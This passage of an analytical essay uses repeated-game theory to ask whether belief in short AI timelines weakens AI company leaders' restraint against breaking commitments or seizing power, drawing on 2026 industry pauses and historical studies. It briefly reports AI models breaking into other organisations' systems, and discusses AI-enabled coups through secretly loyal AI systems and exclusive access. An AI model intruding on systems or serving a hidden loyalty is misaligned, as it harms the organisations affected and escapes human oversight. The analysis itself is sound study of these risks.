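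A leader who is uncertain about p may still do better to wait. Suppose the leader thinks p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1 and will learn which within a year. With the original values, attempting today is worth 5 on average and never attempting is worth 10. Waiting to find out, then attempting only if p is 0.9, is worth 17.5. With V = 3 and L = −6, attempting today is worth 12 and waiting is worth 14.7, so the leader should still wait. But if the opportunity has more than about a 23% chance of disappearing in the meantime and leaving the leader with 3, attempting today is better.

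Outsiders can't distinguish this kind of waiting from restraint, so a company's good record is little evidence of what its leader would do after learning that p is 0.9. The calculation also suggests that fear of a rival's breakthrough could push a leader to act while still very unsure.

Leaders can also misjudge p, and those who overestimate it are the most likely to act. Suppose none of five leaders would expect to gain from an attempt if they judged p correctly, but each has an independent 10% chance of overestimating it enough to try. The chance that at least one tries is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). A failed attempt could still do a great deal of damage, so society has an interest in making it obvious that such moves won't work.

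### When insiders see it first

A leader also has to judge what others know. The people who build a new AI system can test it months before anyone outside hears of it. According to the Indian Express article, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, a second in August or September and a third in September or October. METR's assessment appeared on 5 November. At one doubling every 3.6 months, there was time for about one doubling between the end of the July model's training and the public learning of it.

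Outsiders may also misread the trend. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration became hard to deny only when METR included the unreleased models. Hidden progress makes it harder for rivals to keep to a common pace and leaves courts, legislators and the public with an outdated idea of how much time they have.

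ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that outside observers and policymakers struggle to see how fast research is moving, because most of it happens inside the leading companies. Anthropic nevertheless removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish says the material is commercially sensitive and that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster. He accepts that removing it makes METR's work harder to check.

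Publishing everything could thus speed up the race that outsiders want to monitor, but outsiders can still learn something useful from partial disclosure. METR could say whether Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers know about important evidence they can't see. Omni also reports demands that at least the US Congress see the full version, which would inform some of the people with the power to punish without informing rival developers.

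Anthropic invited METR in, which a company would not do if its leader wanted to keep an opportunity secret. Voluntary access therefore reveals most about the companies that are least worrying in this respect. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development, which would matter most for a company that would otherwise stay silent.

One-sided knowledge is more dangerous if only a few people inside the company have it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit Forethought, examines how a small group could seize power using AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Its three main risk factors are AI systems openly loyal to a few people, AI systems secretly loyal to a few people, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Executives or officials might demand such access on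 grounds of security or productivity. The risk is greatest if one project is well ahead of the rest.

Exclusive access raises p, because the leader has capabilities that nobody else can match and fewer people are in a position to object or raise the alarm. Ordinary employees, who would normally be among the first to notice a dangerous plan, might know no more than the public. Exclusive access might also improve the leader's estimate of p, since a system that is good at strategic planning could assess the leader's chances.

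Suppose p is 0.5 if others have no warning and 0.2 if they do. With the longer future, the threshold is 0.6, so the leader holds back either way. With the shorter future, the threshold is 0.25, so the leader tries if others have no warning and holds back if they do. The prospect of many more years of dealings can therefore restrain the leader even if oversight is poor, but restraint depends more on oversight when people expect few.

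Forethought's researchers recommend that AI developers share information about what their systems can do, and share the capabilities themselves with several independent parties. They suggest leaders might consider seizing power only if a clear opportunity arises, so preventing the opportunity could also keep them from forming the intention. These measures lower p in the formula, and they work even on a leader who places no value on future dealings.

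The measures have to be in place before a leader gains a decisive advantage, because a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. Davidson and his co-authors think some would survive, such as government oversight and limits built into the technology, since no leader can remove those alone. They also argue that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections as long as they don't know who will be able to seize power. If so, uncertainty about who will win makes agreement easier today, and a leader who privately learns that they are about to win has less reason to agree.

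## Whether confident belief in short timelines is enough to weaken restraint

A leader decides whether to keep a promise based on the future they expect, so a mistaken forecast can do as much damage as a correct one. Suppose a leader in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 values next year's payoffs at 95% of this year's. The true chance that dealings end is 10% a year, but the leader is convinced it is 60%. Their effective discount factor is then 0.38, so keeping the commitment looks worth 4.8 and breaking it 5.6, and they break it. At the true 10% chance, keeping it is worth 20.7 and breaking it 10.9, so the leader loses almost half of what restraint would have brought.

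If the rival follows grim trigger, the two companies go on defecting for as long as their dealings last, even after both accept that the forecast was wrong. With a more forgiving rival, they could return to cooperation.

A leader with a long timeline can also abandon restraint, because they think their rival has a short one.

### Patience that the other side doubts

*Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2018) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player knows their own patience but not the other's. Each player either follows grim trigger or always defects. A player cooperates only if they are patient enough and think the other is likely enough to cooperate. The other's choice depends in turn on what they believe about the first player, and so on without limit.

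The required confidence is easy to work out for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let e be a company's effective discount factor and q the chance that its rival follows grim trigger. Against such a rival, cooperating is worth (4e − 2)/(1 − e) more than always defecting. Against a rival that always defects, cooperating costs 1, because the company gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round. Following grim trigger therefore pays if

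q(4e − 2)/(1 − e) ≥ 1 − q

and therefore

q ≥ (1 − e)/(3e − 1).

The last column of the table shows what happens if being exploited for a round costs 10 instead of 1, compared with mutual defection.

| Yearly hazard the company expects | Effective discount factor | Confidence it needs in its rival | Confidence needed if being exploited costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.855 | 9% | 51% |
| 30% | 0.665 | 34% | 84% |
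| 40% | 0.57 | 61% | 94% |
| 50% | 0.475 | No confidence is enough | No confidence is enough |

Even when a timeline is long enough for cooperation to make sense, shortening it means a company must be more confident that its rival will cooperate. With the ordinary payoffs, a company that expects a long future can cooperate despite a lot of doubt about its rival. It needs more confidence if being exploited would do it great harm, as it might in AI if a company that falls behind never catches up.

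False beliefs about each other can be enough to stop patient players from cooperating. In one of Maor and Solan's examples, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 1/3, and a player whose factor is 3/4 is certain that the other's is only 1/4. If both players have a factor of 3/4, both are patient enough to cooperate, but neither does because each is certain that the other is too impatient.

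Cooperation can also fail when both companies are patient but one doubts that the other is. Suppose companies A and B both expect a yearly hazard of 10%, and A knows this about B. But A's chief executive has been telling investors that transformative AI will probably arrive within a year, and B is 95% sure that the executive means it. B therefore expects A to defect, and defects itself. A can foresee this, so it defects too.

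Public confidence in short timelines could have this effect across an industry. Suppose two leaders each privately expect a hazard of 30%. After a year of conferences and interviews in which everyone seems sure that timelines are short, each concludes that there is a 70% chance that the other expects a hazard of at least 50%. Each now gives the other at most a 30% chance of cooperating, which is below the 34% they need to keep their own commitments. Both drop those commitments, even though each still expects a hazard of only 30%. Speakers who exaggerated to attract money or recruits would have done as much harm as sincere ones.

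Even slight doubt has some effect. In another of Maor and Solan's examples, each player knows the other's discount factor almost exactly, but thinks it equally likely to be a little higher or a little lower than their own. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a company exactly at the threshold of 0.5 sees an even chance that its rival is below it and will defect. At 0.5 a company would need to be certain of its rival, so it defects too. A company slightly above 0.5 now faces the same problem, and so does the next one up. The process stops at 0.6, where an even chance is enough. In terms of hazards, the cutoff falls from about 47% to 37% a year. (In Maor and Solan's own game, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2.)

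The damage is smaller if the players' patience is close to common knowledge. If each is nearly certain of the other's exact discount factor, nearly certain that the other is nearly certain, and so on, patient players can nearly always cooperate, provided they ignore very small gains from cheating. Salmi finds that partners cooperate for longer when each keeps her leaving date private, but that is because privacy in her model hides an ending that really is close. Here, privacy would hide the fact that the players are patient. Openness about timelines should therefore help companies that expect a long future and hurt those that don't.

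Beliefs about patience don't fully determine whether players cooperate, however. If each player's discount factor is equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, Maor and Solan find one equilibrium in which everyone with a factor of at least 1/2 cooperates and another in which only those with 3/4 do. A player with a factor of 1/2 cooperates only if they think the other is at least 50% likely to. That chance is two-thirds in the first equilibrium and one-third in the second, so the same forecasts can lead to more restraint or less, depending on what players expect of each other.

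A patient player can sometimes prove their patience by cooperating first. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 is probably impatient. Player 2 can cooperate in the first round while player 1 defects, and both then cooperate from the second round on. With a discount factor of 1/2, player 2 gets a discounted total of 3 this way, compared with 2 from always defecting. An impatient player, with a factor of 1/4, would not do the same. They could cooperate in the first round, then collect the temptation payoff of 4 in the second and 1 in every later round, but that is worth about 1.08 today, less than the 1.33 from always defecting.

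With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one round of lone restraint should not convince a rival, because a company with a discount factor between 0.25 and 0.5 would hold back once to win the rival's trust and then exploit it. Two rounds would deter any company too impatient to cooperate for good. The larger the temptation, the longer a company must hold back alone before its rival should believe it, and companies with short timelines have few rounds in which to do this.

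### Savers who feared a nuclear war

In the 1980s, the polling company Gallup asked people in many countries how likely they thought a world war was within ten years. Someone who expects a nuclear war has less reason to save for old age, so economists could use the answers to check whether people who expected a shorter future saved less.

Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 20 rich countries between 1981 and 1984, controlling for income growth, the age of the population, public pensions and how many older men still worked. Where the share of people who gave a world war at least an even chance was 10 percentage points higher, the net private saving rate was 4.1 points lower. That is a very large effect, since the American rate was 9.6%. But Slemrod gave larger countries more weight, and without the weights the estimate falls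 to about 2.2 points and is no longer statistically significant. He also cites an earlier study by Russett and Lackey that found no consistent link between fear of war and national saving.

*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) comes closer to isolating belief because it compares individuals within one country. All Americans in 1990 faced much the same danger of nuclear war, but they disagreed about how large it was. In telephone surveys that April and October, those who thought war more likely were less likely to be saving, and they planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. This held after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. But the study was observational, so a trait the controls missed could still explain both the fear and the low saving.

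Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, also find that expectations of war lowered American saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993. But in a study of one country over time, it is harder to separate the effect of fear of war from the effects of other changes in the same years.

These studies offer some support for the claim that a false belief can matter. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans thought a world war was at least 50% likely within ten years. No such war came, and those who had saved less faced a future they hadn't expected. But saving is an individual decision, so it can show how people respond to their own forecasts but not to a rival's. Spending one's savings also doesn't break a promise to anyone.

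The direction of the effect may also be different for AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that save more when they expect transformative AI, partly to compete for control of AI labour after it arrives. Savings become more useful in this model, whereas a nuclear war would destroy much of what people had saved. Predicting a person's behaviour therefore requires knowing both their timeline and what they expect to keep its value afterwards.

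### Rulers who expect to lose power

Autocrats are a closer comparison to a leader who might seize power, since they can take other people's property and few people can punish them for it. Suppose a factory is worth 100 and brings the ruler 10 a year in taxes. Ignoring discounting, a ruler who expects five more years in power gets 100 by seizing the factory and 50 by leaving it alone. A ruler who expects twenty more years would get 200 in taxes by leaving it alone, which gives them a selfish reason to respect the owner's rights.

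Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996) tested this idea in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*. They could not observe how long rulers expected to last, so they used the time each had already been in power. In data for 1948 to 1982, an autocrat's chance of facing a coup attempt was 32% in the first year, 20% in the second, and less than 10% in most years after the sixth. An autocrat who has survived for a decade therefore has some reason to expect more remaining years in power than a new autocrat does.

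Clague and colleagues measured property rights in six ways, including credit ratings, currency depreciation and the share of money people kept in banks rather than in cash. Comparing each country with itself over time, they found that five of the six measures improved the longer an autocrat stayed in power. In democracies, only one improved with a leader's time in office. This fits their theory, because courts and elections protect property in a lasting democracy whatever the leader's plans.

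Clague and colleagues also considered other explanations. Respecting property might keep a ruler in power, rather than the reverse. If so, property rights this year should be more closely related to the ruler's tenure next year than to tenure last year, but neither relationship was clearly stronger. Another test used the ruler's age on taking power and the predecessor's tenure to predict how long the ruler would last. It gave mixed results because both were poor predictors. Skilful rulers may also both last longer and govern better. When the researchers allowed for how long each ruler would eventually stay in power, five of the six measures still moved in the expected direction.

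This evidence doesn't separate what rulers believed from how secure they were. A ruler with ten years in office may also have better officials and firmer control of the country. The most useful case would be a ruler who wrongly expected a coup, but we can't identify such rulers from their time in power. The study therefore supports a link between restraint and a ruler's likely future in power, but only indirectly supports a link between restraint and belief.

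It also describes how a shared belief could affect people who don't hold it. An autocrat has power because each officer expects the others to obey. An officer who expected the others to desert would take a great risk by staying loyal. Courts and regulators depend on similar expectations. If prosecutors, inspectors and company staff came to think everyone else expected AI companies to be beyond the law soon, fewer would risk their careers to enforce it. A leader who thought transformative AI was decades away would then have less to fear from breaking a promise, because the people who could punish the leader had given up early.

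### What AI companies did in 2026

If confident belief in short timelines always weakened restraint, AI companies should have shown less restraint in 2026 as evidence of faster progress accumulated. Anthropic fit this prediction in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. But short timelines may not explain that decision, because any company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to drop a promise to stop alone, however far off it thinks transformative AI is.

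Amodei has since explained why he opposes a pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him in November calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". As in September, he cited the technology's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. If Anthropic reasoned the same way in February, its decision didn't depend on believing it would soon be beyond punishment.

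Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg signed the July employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter says that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress. John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist, said he signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate.

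The letter could have opposite effects on restraint. Every company can learn from it that senior people at its rivals expect rapid change, which should make those rivals' promises less believable. But the same people would also welcome a slowdown, and knowing this should make a joint slowdown more believable. Signing the letter committed nobody to slow down, so it is weaker evidence than a company's decision to stop work.

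OpenAI made such decisions in September. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two companies' calls for a slowdown, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest models that month to work on safety. It said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

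The White House accord of the same month was less demanding for the companies because it was voluntary and, as Gan points out, set no limit on speed.

On 30 November, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei adds that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival was three months behind, a six-week delay could halve that lead.

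The pause probably delayed Anthropic by less than six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei admits this will make up for some of the lost time. But Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. On the same day, OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety techniques improve.

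Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. It attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. The prisoner's dilemma would lead us to expect a company to restrain itself a little on its own while asking for much more restraint from everyone together.

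### Explanations that don't depend on timelines

Competition explains the February revision and the short waiting period fairly well, but not why a company would slow down alone. Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance about the others. Anthropic still went ahead with its delay without a binding agreement.

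Incidents most directly explain OpenAI's decisions. KTVU lists cases between July and September in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A company has good reason to stop and repair a model that does this, whether it expects transformative AI in two years or twenty. Amodei denies that an incident caused Anthropic's November delay, but earlier incidents may have helped convince him that the company needed higher standards.

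Fear of regulation may have mattered too. The heads of four leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on 12 September, when midterm elections were less than two months away and members of Congress were calling for action. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that publicly putting safety first might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. He also quotes David Sacks, a former Trump official, who challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks said that if they didn't, people would know they had only been trying to shape regulation in their own favour.

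Both companies have since done some of what Sacks asked, which counts against the view that the September statements were only public relations. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that both also promised to admit the embedded evaluators proposed in Amodei's plan. Their financial interests are mixed. According to Martin, AI stocks fell after the September statements, so calling for a slowdown had a financial cost. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after selling about $81 billion of shares, so any goodwill from the announcement came too late to raise the sale price. It could still have hoped to please regulators, customers or its own staff.

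The year's events count against the claim that belief in short timelines is always enough to end restraint. Amodei thinks AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without human involvement, yet his company, Anthropic, gave up time in a close race. He also thinks that moving too fast could end in disaster, and a leader has more reason to slow down as a shared danger gets closer. Belief in short timelines might still have weakened Anthropic's restraint. Perhaps a leader who expected another twenty years of competition would have waited 60 days instead of 14, but nobody can observe what that leader would have done.

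Anthropic's delay could also be the kind of signal that Maor and Solan describe. A company that expected no further dealings with its rivals would gain nothing by earning their trust. But rivals can't tell whether Anthropic slowed down to earn trust, to avoid an accident or to please regulators, so they learn less from the delay than player 1 learns from a round of lone cooperation.

### What would isolate the effect of belief

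None of this conduct measures willingness to seize power, because the companies were deciding how fast and how carefully to build AI. The stated aims of Anthropic's delay were better security and alignment. Both are sensible goals for an honest company, but they would also help a leader who wanted sole control of an obedient system.

To learn more, researchers would need to know what leaders privately expect. Executives and board members could deposit dated forecasts with a trusted outsider, stating when they expect transformative AI, when they think their rivals expect it, and whether they think courts will still have power over them afterwards. Researchers could later compare these forecasts with decisions that cost the companies similar amounts. Public statements are a poor substitute, because leaders make them with investors, recruits and governments in mind.

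Researchers would also need events that change beliefs without changing AI itself. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected its time-horizon estimates downward, though the models had not changed. If companies regularly became more careful about their commitments after downward corrections and less careful after upward ones, belief would be a likely cause. A single correction this small doesn't show much.

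An experiment could separate the effect of a leader's own forecast from the effect of what they think a rival expects. Researchers could have managers at technology companies play a game with an uncertain end, show each manager evidence for either an early or a late end, and tell them which evidence the other player had seen. If managers who expected a late end cooperated less when they knew the other player expected an early one, that would suggest that beliefs about rivals can weaken restraint on their own. To test more than ordinary competition, the game would need a move that ends it and takes the other player's earnings.

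Researchers could confidentially survey the people inside AI companies who might have to stop a leader, asking how long they expect courts and regulators to matter and whether they would report a superior who broke the law. Like the Americans whom Russett and Slemrod studied, employees of one company face the same situation but disagree about how soon the end will come. If those with the shortest timelines were the least willing to report, a leader would have less to fear from them, even if their timelines were wrong.
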